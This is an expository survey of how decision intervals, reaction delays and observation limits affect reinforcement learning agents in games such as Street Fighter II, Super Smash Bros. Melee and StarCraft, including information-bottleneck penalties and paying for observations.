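*For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers, 2026) tested fixed and learned intervals between decisions in Street Fighter II, a two-character fighting game that runs at 60 frames a second.

Their agents played the character Ryu and saw only the screen pixels. They could combine eight kinds of movement with different attacks, or use a single action to perform a special move that normally takes a sequence of button presses. They earned reward for causing damage and winning, and lost it for taking damage. Each trained with PPO for 10 million steps against the game's scripted version of Ryu, at eight difficulty settings.

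Some agents used a fixed interval of 4, 8, 16 or 60 frames. Others had an interval that changed at random after each decision. A third group chose their own interval through a separate output, much as in FiGAR. The researchers also tried one agent that treated every combination of move and duration as a separate action, but it won only 69% of its games against Ryu and they did not pursue it.

They then tested the remaining agents on 11 characters that the agents had never fought. The last column averages those results, giving each character equal weight.

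| Frames between decisions | Wins against Ryu | Average wins against unseen characters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 4 | 74% | 14% |
| Fixed, 8 | 89% | 11% |
| Fixed, 16 | 100% | 7% |
| Fixed, 60 | 100% | 10% |
| Random, 4 to 8 | 79% | 7% |
| Random, 4 to 16 | 80% | 33% |
| Chosen by agent, 4 to 8 | 77% | 22% |
| Chosen by agent, 4 to 16 | 83% | 25% |
| Chosen by agent, 4 to 16 or 32 | 100% | 22% |

Against Ryu, the slower agents did best. Each agent played 100 games, so the gap between 74% and 100% is too large to be luck in the games. It probably comes from training, as with AlphaStar's lower rating under looser caps, because an agent that decides every four frames could act like a slower one by repeating its actions.

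Nguyen and colleagues attribute the advantage to easier exploration and credit assignment. Agents with longer intervals between decisions may also have looked further ahead and seen more of the game, if the experiments applied the discount factor and counted training steps per decision.

The agents that chose their own intervals also tended to pick long ones. The researchers examined the agent that could choose intervals of 4 to 16 frames. They expected it to decide more often when it was close to its opponent or low on health, but found no apparent relation to either. It kept choosing long intervals and repeating the same few moves, which was enough to beat scripted Ryu most of the time.

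The agent with a fixed interval of 16 never lost to Ryu in testing, but it won at most 5% of its games against ten of the 11 unseen characters. It won 60% against Bison, the hardest of the 11. A repeated move that happens to beat Bison's script would explain this pattern, whereas a general improvement in fighting skill would not produce it.

With further training, the agent mostly learned new tricks rather than how to fight better. Nguyen and colleagues trained the agent that could choose intervals of 4 to 16 frames for another 2 million steps against the other characters. Separate copies, each trained against one character, won 58% of their games on average, while a single agent trained against all the characters in turn won 63%. The single agent strongly favoured one special move at any one time, and that move changed as the opponent changed. An agent trained from scratch for the full 10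 million steps could win every game against any one of the characters, so each character's script probably has its own weakness.

The agent whose decision interval varied at random between 4 and 16 frames did best against unseen characters, winning 33% of its games. It was also the only one to beat every character at least once. Random timing may spoil tricks that depend on a precise rhythm, so that the agent has to learn moves that work more generally. But an agent whose interval varied between 4 and 8 frames won only 7% of its games, so if this explanation is right, the variation has to be fairly wide.

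The poor results against unseen characters are consistent enough to trust, but the ranking of the agents by these averages is much less certain. Each agent played only 20 games against each character, so an agent that would win one game in ten could easily have scored zero. The agents also picked their most likely action 99% of the time, so many of the 20 games may have been nearly identical. Each row also seems to describe a single trained agent, and another agent trained the same way might learn a different move and succeed against different characters.

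### When fewer decisions are a real saving

An agent can decide less often with little loss in performance when a good action stays good for a while. Sharma and colleagues tested this in Swimmer, a simulated task in which a jointed body moves through fluid. Their agent held each action for about ten steps and scored 337, compared with 365 for an agent that decided at every step. Its score was about 8% lower, with about a tenth as many decisions.

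Making fewer decisions mostly saves computation. Kalyanakrishnan, Aravindan and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that frame skip can also reduce sensing, since the agent ignores whatever happens between decisions. TempoRL doesn't reduce sensing during training, because it learns from every step, but Biedenkapp and colleagues suggest that a trained agent could look only at the end of each hold. Fewer decisions don't necessarily save energy, since a robot that makes one decision to hold its motors at full power for a second still uses a great deal of electricity.

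None of these agents was penalized for making decisions, either. They held actions because it helped them learn or score, and that benefit can disappear. In a simple grid world, TempoRL first learned to reach the goal with very few decisions, then began making more of them after about 6,000 practice runs. Biedenkapp and colleagues explain that several durations had reached the same value, so the program picked among them at random. A designer who wants few decisions for their own sake would need to limit or penalize them.

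The Street Fighter agents also made fewer decisions, and during training their success would have looked much like Swimmer's, with a high score and little computation. Both could act without frequent observations because something was predictable, but the Swimmer agent can rely on the physics of the body and the fluid, which will be the same in the next trial, while the Street Fighter agents relied on one opponent's script. Making one decision a second would be an excellent solution if the designer only wanted to beat that script with little computation, but it was an exploit if the designer wanted an agent that could fight other opponents.

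The surest way to tell the two apart is to change whatever the agent might be relying on, as Nguyen and colleagues did by changing the opponent. Another check is whether the agent looks more often when more is at stake. TempoRL made long moves early in the game Q*bert and shorter ones once it had covered most of the board, whereas the Street Fighter agent's timing had no apparent connection to danger. This check is weaker because one long interval might be right throughout a slow enough task.

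Nguyen and colleagues suggest that future work limit the number of decisions per second or per game, so that agents have to use them where they matter. They also recommend stronger opponents. This change is probably more important, because a limit on decisions would hardly affect an agent that can win by repeating one move once a second.

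## Reaction delay

A reaction delay sets a minimum time between an event and the agent's response, but doesn't change how often the agent acts. An agent that decides only once a second but has no delay can respond immediately to something that happens just before a decision. An agent that acts 30 times a second with a quarter-second delay always has seven or eight actions waiting to take effect, all chosen before it saw the current state of the game.

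In *At Human Speed* (2018), Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum ran what they believed was the first deliberate test of deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, under a reaction delay. They tested mainly on Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fast fighting game from 2001 in which players try to knock each other off a platform. People take about 250 milliseconds (ms) on average to react to something they see, or 15 frames of the game. The researchers considered 200 ms, or 12 frames, the shortest plausible human reaction time.

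An earlier agent's results gave good reason to suspect that reaction speed mattered. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes the agent, which had no added delay. All ten professionals who played against it lost more lives than they took, according to a Quartz report quoted in Slashdot's *Machine-Learning AI Now Beats Humans At Super Smash Bros. Melee*.

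### The action queue

To create a delay of d steps, the researchers put a queue of d actions between the agent and the game. At each step, the agent's new action joins the back of the queue and the game executes the one at the front. With d = 3, an action chosen at step 10 takes effect at step 13.

The screen alone no longer tells the agent what it needs to know. A fighter standing at the edge of the platform may be about to step back to safety or to walk off, depending on which actions are in the queue. The game is no longer Markov unless the state includes the queue as well. If S is the set of game states and A the set of actions, the number of states grows from |S| to

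|S| × |A|^d.

Adding the pending actions to the state turns each game state into a million states when there are ten possible actions and a delay of six steps. Walsh and colleagues showed in 2008 that this growth makes the approach intractable. A neural network can generalise between similar states instead of treating each one separately, but it still has to predict the effects of the pending actions before choosing the next one.

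### What a delay costs

A delay hurts an ideal player only when something happens that the player couldn't have predicted. In a perfectly predictable game, the delay would have almost no effect, because the player could calculate where its pending actions would lead and choose its next action for that situation.

Suppose an opponent attacks high or low with equal probability. The matching block earns 1 point, the wrong block earns nothing, and stepping out of range earns 0.7 points either way. An agent that sees the attack in time always blocks correctly and earns 1 point. An agent that must choose before the attack begins earns only 0.5 points on average by blocking, so it does better by stepping away.

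If s′ is the state in which the action takes effect, and Q(s′, a) is the value of action a there, then for a single decision

max over a of E[Q(s′, a)] ≤ E[max over a of Q(s′, a)].

The left side is the best the delayed agent can do, since it must choose one action for all the states that might follow. The right side is the best an agent can do if it sees the state before choosing. The two sides are equal if the delayed agent can predict s′ exactly, or if one action is best in every likely state. Otherwise the delay lowers the best possible return, and it can also change which strategy is best, as in the blocking example.

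### Scores under delay

Firoiu and colleagues first trained agents on six Atari games. The agents made a decision every four frames, with a delay of zero to five decisions (up to 333 ms), and each played 200 million frames. Longer delays led to significantly lower scores in five of the games, but results in Ms. Pac-Man were mixed.

In Melee, agents trained for one day against the game's built-in opponent at its hardest setting. Each step of delay added 50 ms, up to 250 ms. Agents with longer delays learned more slowly and ended with much lower rewards.

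All of these agents could see the queue of pending actions, so in principle they had the information they needed. The built-in Melee opponent is also mostly deterministic, so an ideal player could have predicted much of its behavior. This suggests that much of the drop in Melee performance came from the difficulty of learning under a delay rather than from the delay's effect on the best possible play.

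Melee is hard to predict. Each character is in one of more than 300 animation states, such as running, crouching or performing a particular attack, and the best action depends heavily on which one. Whether an attack hits also depends on small differences in distance, so a slightly wrong guess about position can ruin a good move.

### Predicting the present

People also have to act on old information, and the brain seems to compensate by predicting. In an optical illusion called the flash-lag effect, people see a moving object slightly ahead of where their eyes last registered it. This kind of prediction helps explain how someone with slow reactions can return a tennis serve.

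Firoiu and colleagues gave their agents a similar ability. They trained a second network, P, to predict the next state from the current state and an action. At time t the agent sees the state s_t and knows the d actions in the queue, from a_(t−d) to a_(t−1). It then applies the network once for each of them:

ŝ₀ = s_t

ŝ_(i+1) = P(ŝ_i, a_(t−d+i)).

After d rounds, the agent has an estimate of the state in which its next action will take effect, and it chooses the action for that state. It then faces nearly the same problem as an agent with no delay, except that its estimate may be wrong.

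The prediction network combines two guesses:

P(s, a) = F × (s + D) + (1 − F) × N.

D is a small adjustment to the current state, which suits a character's position as it drifts through the air. N is an entirely new state, which suits a sudden change, such as when a hit stuns a character. F is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much each guess counts for each part of the state. The researchers trained all three by comparing each prediction with what happened.

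They also changed how the agent learned from rewards. An action chosen at time t can't affect anything until t + d, so they counted rewards only from t + d onward. The value function, which estimates how well the game is going, could use the true state at t + d because it runs only during training, when that state has already been recorded.

The network's predictions are weakest for the opponent, which it treats as part of the environment. For positions, it learns to predict an average. If the opponent is equally likely to jump left or right, the network will tend to predict a position in the middle, where the opponent is unlikely to be.

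Firoiu and colleagues compared three agents with a delay of four steps of three frames each (about 217 ms). One predicted all four steps, one predicted two and one made no predictions. Against the built-in opponent, prediction made the results slightly worse, which they explain by saying that this opponent is easy to exploit and that the prediction network slows down training. But when the three agents trained against each other, the one that predicted all four steps won by a wide margin, and predicting only two was not enough.

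None of these comparisons included an agent without a delay, so they don't show how much of the performance lost to the delay was recovered by prediction. The researchers also didn't test prediction on the Atari games.

### The matches against Professor Pro

The final test was against Professor Pro, the top Melee player in the UK, who was ranked 41st in the world. These agents made a decision every two frames. An agent with a delay of d steps and f frames per step has an average reaction time of

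d × f + (f − 1)/2 frames,

where the second term is the average wait for the next decision. At 60 frames a second, a delay of six steps is therefore 12.5 frames, or about 208 ms, and a delay of seven steps is 14.5 frames, or about 242 ms.

| Average reaction time | Steps predicted | Days of training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 ms | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 208 ms | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 242 ms | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

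The agent in the last row is the one above it after another week of training with the longer delay.

The agents with prediction won games against a very strong player at close to human reaction speed, which is impressive. The evidence that prediction made the difference is weaker. If prediction had no effect, and the three wins at 208 ms fell at random among the 14 games, the agent with prediction would get all three about 15% of the time. The comparison between agents is better evidence. Training time also supports an effect of prediction, since the agent without it lost every game despite training for more than twice as long.

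The earlier agent, which had no delay, beat ten professionals, while the delayed agents lost to one. The agents trained differently and faced different people, so the delay may not explain the whole difference in results. But the difference is consistent with the drop in scores under controlled conditions, and it suggests that much of the earlier agent's advantage came from its fast reactions.

Prediction also takes time to compute, which limits how much delay this method can handle. With nine steps of prediction, the agent couldn't run fast enough to play against a person in real time.

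### Later Melee agents

Later projects made Melee agents more human-like in style by starting from recordings of human play. *Project Nabla* (2022) used almost 100,000 recordings from tournament setups and trained its agent with a delay of only two frames, about 33 ms. *Project Nabla writeup* (2022) acknowledges that the project didn't deal with delay, and that many players think an AI is only fair if its reaction time is comparable to a human's. According to vladfi1 in *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)*, the successor to Firoiu's original agent, Phillip, plays much more like a human because it starts by copying human games.

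Copying people probably slows an agent's reactions at first, even without an imposed delay, because the people in the recordings were responding to what they had seen a fifth of a second or more earlier. But the agent receives newer information than they were acting on. If it is then trained to win, it has a strong incentive to use that information, and its reactions may become superhuman even though it still seems to play like a person.

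### AlphaStar's two delays

AlphaStar reacted late for two reasons. First, network latency and computation caused a delay, which Vinyals and colleagues measured at about 110 ms, between the agent observing a frame and the game executing its action. Second, the agent chose with each action how long to wait before observing the game again. These waits averaged 370 ms but could last several seconds, and the agent couldn't respond to unexpected events until the wait ended.

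If every wait lasted exactly 370 ms, an unexpected event at a random moment would go unseen for 185 ms on average. Adding the latency gives a reaction time of about 295 ms. The real average would be higher, because a random event is more likely to fall within a long wait than a short one.

By this estimate, AlphaStar took longer to react to random surprises than the 250 ms an average person needs for a simple visual reaction. But surprises in StarCraft aren't spread evenly. An agent that looks more often during battles could react in little more than 110 ms when speed matters most and still have a slow average reaction time. Average APM was a poor measure of AlphaStar's speed for the same reason.

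AlphaStar's results also can't show how a delay affects learning. The 110 ms latency occurred only in real-time matches, so the agent learned its strategy without it. The agent trained with the waits, but chose their length itself. But its Grandmaster rating shows that an agent can play StarCraft very well with a latency it never trained under. Melee is a faster game, so the same latency would probably hurt performance more there.

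### Would a delay alone lead to planning?

AlphaStar's designers combined several limits, including a cap on actions. A simpler proposal, made in online discussion after its first matches against professionals, was to give the agent a delay of 400 to 500 ms and leave everything else unrestricted. Fast, precise clicking would be of little use to an agent that was always half a second behind, so it would have to win by planning seconds or minutes ahead. Designers would also have only one number to adjust, and wouldn't need to measure how fast and accurately people click. The proposal is meant to produce interesting strategies, so it matters little whether the limit matches a human one.

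The blocking example supports part of this argument, because an agent that can't see an attack in time does better to avoid situations where it would have to react. The Melee results also show that delay weakens agents that depend on reflexes.

But an agent with a long delay can still control its units quickly in many ways. A soldier under steady fire loses health at a fairly predictable rate, so the agent can order it to retreat half a second early. AlphaStar also selects its targets directly, so a late order still reaches a moving enemy that a late mouse click might miss. And a delayed agent can still give orders on three fronts at once. Firoiu and colleagues point out that an agent deciding every two frames, as theirs did against Professor Pro, takes 1,800 actions a minute, while top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400.

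The Melee agents also handled the delay without planning. Their prediction network looked ahead only to the moment when the next action would take effect, so they could keep reacting as if there were almost no delay. Firoiu and colleagues suggest running the network further into the future so that the agent could plan, but they warn that its errors would build up quickly and that a search for the best plan would tend to exploit them.

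Slow agents can also succeed without planning, as the Street Fighter agents did by repeating a few moves. A long decision interval differs from a delay, but an agent that has memorised a routine doesn't need to react in either case.

Training two delayed agents against each other could favour quick attacks. If neither agent can respond within half a second, the defender can't react in time to block a faster attack and has to guess. The attacker may do well by forcing one guess after another.

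Firoiu and colleagues hoped that human limits would lead to "more interesting and relatable strategies", but they reported scores and wins rather than the strategies the agents used. The case for delay alone is therefore mostly theoretical. A long delay should weaken tactics that depend on reacting to surprises. A designer would probably also need an action cap to stop an agent from winning through precise control of predictable events.

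### The proposed match between Grok 5 and T1

A more recent proposal combines a delay with other limits. In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a match between Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI, and the best human team at League of Legends, a game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. Sheep Esports (2025) reported that T1, the reigning world champions from South Korea, accepted, and that a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's developer, expressed interest.

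GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI* gives Musk's two conditions for the match. Grok would have to view the monitor through a camera, with vision no better than 20/20, and its "reaction latency and click rate" could be no faster than a human's. Musk also claimed that Grok 5 could play any game by reading the instructions, so the match is meant to test a general model rather than a specialised agent like those DeepMind and Firoiu built.

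Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, T1's best-known player, considers the speed limit essential. According to NOWnews, he said the match would be meaningless if the AI could dodge every attack in 0.0 seconds, and that judgement and strategic movement should decide it. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, warned on the same television programme that the match would be extremely dangerous for Faker without such limits.

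The conditions don't specify what counts as human reaction time. The average of 250 ms is for a simple response, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. A player in a team fight has to recognise an attack, work out where it will land and choose where to move, which takes longer. If Grok could do all of this in 250 ms, it would meet the limit and still react faster than any of its opponents. A fairer limit would be based on how long professionals take to respond during real fights. Combining the camera, the delay and the click limit may well make the contest better, but the result wouldn't show the effect of the delay alone.

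By November 2026, Musk was still describing Grok 5 as a future model. Financial News (2025) had reported that xAI planned to unveil it in the first quarter of 2026, and in April IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* found no confirmed date for the match. On 10 November, Musk predicted that Grok 5 should overtake a rival model within two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). A match in 2026 is therefore unlikely. T1 is also about to lose its title, because it lost its world championship semi-final to the Chinese team Bilibili Gaming on 9 November, as Mein-MMO reported in *T1 scheitert bei den Worlds 2026, sorgt sogar bei Kommentatoren für Freudentränen* (2026). If Musk still wants to play the best human team, he may need to challenge a different one.

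## Restricting and pricing what the agent observes

Musk's condition that Grok watch the game through a camera would limit what Grok sees as well as how fast it plays. A program that reads a game's data directly can follow every visible unit on the map at once, which no person can do. If a designer takes some of that information away, the agent has to remember, predict or choose where to look. The designer can also leave the information available and reduce the agent's reward for using it.

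### AlphaStar's camera

StarCraft players see one part of the map in detail and the rest only on a small overview map. The AlphaStar agents that beat MaNa five times in December 2018 instead received details of every unit not hidden by the fog of war, wherever it was. For a live match in January 2019, DeepMind trained a version that had to move a camera around the map, and MaNa beat it.

Korzekwa considers three possible reasons for the camera agent's loss to MaNa. The agent may have struggled to control the camera, it may have trained for too short a time, or all of the agents may have had flaws that MaNa had by then learned to exploit. The camera agent seemed less willing to split its army and less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map, which would make sense if it could no longer see both places at once and had to remember what was happening elsewhere. But it had also trained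 for only half as long as the agents that beat MaNa, and agents with that much training had lost 94% of their games against them.

Korzekwa suspects the camera and the short training mattered most, but a single match isn't enough evidence to be sure. He also finds it hard to dismiss the flaws, because later versions of AlphaStar didn't seem to learn defences against such tricks either.

Vinyals and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training agents to imitate human games, with and without the camera, and testing them against the game's built-in elite opponent. The agent without the camera won 96% of its games and the agent with it won 87%, so the agent with the camera lost roughly three times as often. Neither agent had gone through reinforcement learning, which might have taught the camera agent to look around more efficiently or the other to make better use of its full view.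 The camera's effect on a fully trained agent could therefore be larger or smaller.

The camera interface still gave AlphaStar advantages over a human looking at a screen. It received a list of units instead of pixels, could select its own units anywhere on the map, and could target places outside the camera view more accurately than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues report that the agent didn't seem to exploit these abilities, and they attribute this to what it had learned from human games.

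The restriction applied only to the policy. During training, the value function also received information about the opponent's side of the game. In a separate test against fixed opponents, agents trained with this extra information won 82% of their games on average, compared with 22% for agents trained without it. A designer can therefore restrict what an agent sees while it plays without restricting the information used to train it.

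### Patches and missing frames

In 2020, Yujin Tang, Duong Nguyen and David Ha restricted vision much more severely. Their agent drove a simulated racing car from a picture of the track. A self-attention layer, which compares every small patch of the picture with every other, scored the patches and selected the top ten. The part of the agent that steered received only the positions of those ten. The agent drove well with less than a thousandth as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as earlier agents. It also kept driving when the researchers changed irrelevant details, such as the scene's colours, while conventional agents failed.

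This restriction limits what the agent uses, but it doesn't reduce how much the agent has to sense. Goyal, Bengio and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck* that an agent with this kind of attention still has to take in the whole input to decide which parts matter.

Another approach is to withhold entire observations at random. Daniel Freeman, Luke Metz and David Ha introduced this method, observational dropout, in 2019. At each step, their agent received the real observation with a fixed probability. Otherwise, it received a substitute that its own internal network generated from the previous observation and action. If the probability is 10%, the agent waits ten steps on average for the next real observation, and more than 20 steps about one time in eight.

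The researchers rewarded the agent only for doing its task, not for predicting accurately. The network still learned to predict, because the agent did better when the substitutes contained useful information about what it was missing. Its predictions were imperfect but often good enough to act on. Firoiu and colleagues, by contrast, trained their Melee agent's prediction network directly.

### When less information helps

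Withholding information can't raise the best possible return, but it can stop an agent from relying on the wrong cue. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine studied this problem, known as causal confusion, in agents that learned without rewards by imitating an expert's recorded behaviour.

In one example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. An agent that learns from recordings of the dashboard and the road can predict most of the driver's braking from the light alone, because a driver who is already braking usually continues for a moment. When the agent drives, this rule fails, since the light doesn't come on until the agent has braked. Without the light in view, the agent has to learn from the road that drivers brake for pedestrians.

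The researchers found the same effect in several Atari games when they displayed the previous action on the screen. The extra information helped the agents predict the expert's recorded actions but made them play worse.

An agent that learns from rewards is less likely to make this mistake, because it tries out actions and finds that waiting for the light leads to crashes. But it can still depend on a cue that works in training and fails elsewhere. Deleting inputs also requires knowing which ones are misleading, since others are useful, such as the brake lights of the car in front. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained policies on many different subsets of the inputs, then chose among them using a few trials in the environment or a few questions to the expert.

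### When the inputs block learning

Some observations make a task almost impossible to learn. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) had a language model write short programs that define what an agent observes and what it earns reward for. Each search tried 30 candidates. The researchers trained agents with each one, measured how often the agents succeeded, and gave the results to the language model so it could write a better version.

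In one task, the agent has 80 steps to put one object next to another on a 9 by 9 grid. By default, it sees a 7 by 7 area around itself as a flat list of numbers and earns a point only when it succeeds. When the search could change only the reward, agents succeeded 2% of the time, even though the new reward gave credit for partial progress. When the search could change only the observations, they succeeded 99% of the time. In a retest with ten fresh training runs, the agents with the new reward succeeded 19% of the time, still far behind those with the new observations.

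The pattern was the opposite in a task where a robot arm had to follow a moving target with an average error below 2 centimetres. Changing only the observations left the success rate at 0%, while changing only the reward raised it to about 70%. The original observations already contained what the arm needed, but rewarding only complete success gave it almost nothing to learn from.

In the gridworld experiments, the language model's programs could read the simulator's entire state, including objects outside the agent's usual view, so the result does not show that seeing less helps. Across the tasks, the programs often calculated distances and directions between relevant objects. The agents may have improved because they had more information, because it was better organised, or both.

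Results from the robot arm provide some evidence that too many inputs can hurt performance. When the search changed both the observations and the reward, the arm succeeded only 45% of the time, less often than when the search changed only the reward. Jaswal and colleagues blame the complexity of the new observations. The language model tended to include more inputs than necessary, such as 174 numbers for the easiest gridworld task, and the researchers suggest that future searches penalise unnecessary inputs.

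### A price on information

Counting inputs is a crude way to measure how much an agent observes, because one number can matter more than a hundred others. A better measure is mutual information, which describes how much the agent's actions depend on the state. If p(s) is the probability of state s, π(a|s) the probability that the agent takes action a in that state, and p(a) how often it takes action a overall, then

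I(S; A) = Σ p(s) π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s) / p(a)],

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The result is in bits. An agent that acts the same way in every state uses 0 bits. An agent that takes a different action in each of four equally likely states uses 2.

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start with a hard limit on information. They split the policy into an encoder, which turns the state into an internal code Z, and a second network, which chooses an action from Z. The agent then maximises its expected return E[R] while the information that Z carries about the state stays below a limit I_c:

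max E[R], subject to I(Z; S) ≤ I_c.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to replace the limit with a price β on any information above it, which gives E[R] − β(I(Z; S) − I_c). Since βI_c is the same for every policy, it doesn't affect which policy is best. This leaves the information-bottleneck objective,

J = E[R] − β I(Z; S).

A higher penalty corresponds to a tighter limit on how much information the code carries about the state. The actions can't carry more of this information than the code does, so the limit also applies to I(S; A).

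### Four colours and four buttons

A small example shows how an agent responds to a penalty on information. Suppose a light shows one of four equally likely colours, and the agent earns 1 point for pressing the matching button but loses β points for each bit of information its choice carries about the colour. An agent that always presses the right button uses 2 bits, while one that guesses uses none and is right a quarter of the time.

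Let q be the probability that the agent presses the right button, with the other three buttons equally likely. Every button is then equally common overall, so p(a) = 1/4, and the information comes to

I(q) = 2 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ [(1 − q)/3].

The agent maximises q − βI(q). At the maximum, a slightly higher q adds as much reward as it costs in information, so

1 = β log₂ [3q/(1 − q)],

and solving for q gives

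q = 2^(1/β) / (3 + 2^(1/β)).

| Price per bit, β | Accuracy | Bits used | Points after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 1.44 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Unlike the actions in the earlier StarCraft example, which were all worth the same, information has diminishing returns. The first third of a bit raises the agent's accuracy from 0.25 to 0.57, while the last half bit or so raises it only from 0.91 to 1. The agent therefore uses gradually less information as the price rises, and its accuracy never quite falls to the level of guessing.

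The result changes if one colour is more common. Suppose the light is red 70% of the time and each of the other colours appears 10% of the time. Above a price of about 0.36 points per bit, the best policy is a habit of pressing the red button every time. This earns 0.7 points without using any information, and checking the colour would add less than its price.

### Default behaviour

Real tasks involve similar habits. A walking robot mostly has to keep walking, wherever it is going. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) describes how an agent can learn such a habit alongside its main policy, as a second policy π₀ called the default. The agent receives a penalty whenever its action probabilities differ from the default's.

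The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a default that can't see the state at all, the average penalty, measured in bits, is

E[KL(π(·|s) ‖ π₀)] = I(S; A) + KL(p ‖ π₀),

where p again describes how often the agent takes each action overall. The second term is never negative, so the penalty is at least as large as the information the agent uses. The two are equal when the default matches the agent's average behaviour.

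For a given default, Tirumala and colleagues show that the best policy is

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

with Q and V as before, except that they now include future penalties, and with rewards on a scale where the penalty has a weight of 1. The agent starts from the default and shifts probability towards actions that are worth more in the current state. In the example with equally likely colours, the default gives each button a weight of 1. At a price of 0.5, the right button's weight rises to 2^(1/0.5) = 4, so the agent presses it four times in seven, as in the table.

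If the default policy received everything the agent observes, it could copy the agent exactly and the penalty would disappear. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) therefore withheld the goal from the default in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*. In their tests with simulated bodies, the default usually received joint positions but not the target's location. It could learn how to walk but not where to go, so the penalty fell mainly on the agent's use of information about the target.

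One of their agents controlled a four-legged body that had to reach a series of targets. Between targets, it behaved much like the default policy. The penalty rose sharply near a target, where the agent had to stop and turn. The agent could still use information about the target when this changed what it should do.

The default also made learning considerably faster when rewards were rare and the body was complex, but it made little or no difference when rewards were frequent or the body was simple. Galashov and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards already give the agent enough guidance, and that a simple body has few habits to learn.

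They found a similar effect in three-dimensional mazes and other first-person tasks, where the agent had 648 possible actions. Even a default that received no observations improved the results. It learned to favor moving forward, giving it a probability of about 70%, compared with 10% for moving backward. With a smaller, hand-picked set of actions, the default brought no improvement. Its main benefit in these tasks was probably to narrow the search, much as removing unnecessary buttons did for Kanervisto's agents.

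AlphaStar's penalty for departing from a policy that imitates human players has the same form, with the imitation policy as the default. But that policy receives all of AlphaStar's observations, so the penalty preserves a human style of play without encouraging the agent to use less information.

### New environments

An agent that uses less information about its training environment may also cope better with a different one, because it can't memorise as many details. Lu and colleagues tested this on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. They trained agents with pole lengths from 0.45 to 0.55 units and forces on the cart from 7 to 13, then tested them with lengths from 0.1 to 1.7 and forces from 1 to 40.

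An ordinary agent and an agent penalized for taking in information both did well in training. The ordinary agent failed with unfamiliar pole lengths, while the penalized agent adapted to almost every combination. On a simulated running robot, the penalty also improved results for most unfamiliar body densities, especially low ones, although both agents did worse outside their training range.

Too large a penalty on the information an agent takes from its observations harms the policy. Lu and colleagues tested CartPole agents on 20 unfamiliar combinations. The agents succeeded on more of them as the penalty, β, rose from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, but their performance dropped sharply at higher values. A large penalty at the start of training also makes it hard to learn a good policy, so the researchers started with no penalty and raised it gradually.

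The best value of β differs between tasks. In small mazes, agents with β = 0.05 learned a new layout about twice as fast as ordinary agents, while β = 0.0001 made almost no difference. CartPole agents that do equally well in training can perform very differently in other environments, so a designer who wants this benefit needs some unfamiliar environments for tuning β and others for testing the result.

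### Deciding whether to look

So far, the penalty has applied to the information an agent uses, while its sensors still deliver everything. Often, though, taking a reading costs money or uses energy, and the agent has to decide whether to take it without knowing what it will show.

For a single decision, the most that a look can be worth is the same gap that a reaction delay can cost,

E[max over a of Q(s, a)] − max over a of E[Q(s, a)].

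With four equally likely colours, looking raises the expected reward from 0.25 to 1, so the agent should look if doing so deducts less than 0.75 points. If the light is red 70% of the time, looking raises the expected reward by only 0.3 points. Looking doesn't raise it at all if the same action is best whatever the agent would see.

Goyal and colleagues built an agent that makes this choice. They divided its inputs into a standard part, which is always available, and a privileged part, whose use the objective penalizes. In one maze task, the standard input is the agent's view of the squares in front of it, and the privileged input is the position of the goal relative to the agent. A network takes only the standard input and outputs the probability of reading the privileged one. If the agent doesn't read the privileged input, it receives random noise instead. The objective subtracts β times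 the information that the agent's actions carry about the privileged input.

The researchers trained agents in mazes with two small rooms and tested them in mazes with 12 larger ones. They also tested the agents on finding an object in a grid of nine rooms, which were larger than those in training.

| Access to the goal's position | Reached the goal, 12 rooms | Found the object, largest rooms |
|---|---|---|
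| Always | 49% | 24% |
| At random | 41% | 12% |
| As an extra action with a small fixed price | 43% | 16% |
| Chosen by the network, with a price on information | 60% | 52% |

The agent that chose when to observe the goal's position did better than the one that always observed it. Both had access to the full information, so the difference has to come from what they learned in training. Goyal and colleagues argue that an agent needs the goal's position near doors and junctions, where it has to choose a direction, and can otherwise ignore it. An agent that learns this rule can apply it in a larger maze.

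A fixed price is the simplest way to charge for an observation, but its low scores show that a price alone evidently doesn't guarantee good decisions about when to observe. However, the two methods also differ in how they train the agent and calculate the charge, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

In another maze, the privileged input came from a planning program that required a lot of computation. The agent made 72% of its requests near junctions and 28% in corridors. In a task where ten agents had to coordinate, each used messages from the others only 34% of the time. They finished slightly closer to their targets than agents that communicated constantly, with an average distance of 5.22 compared with 5.44.

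### Paying for measurements

In materials research, medicine and deep-sea exploration, a single measurement can be expensive. *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn, 2023) presents DMSOA, an algorithm for such tasks. The agent chooses an action, then how many steps to repeat it, and measures the environment only after the last step.

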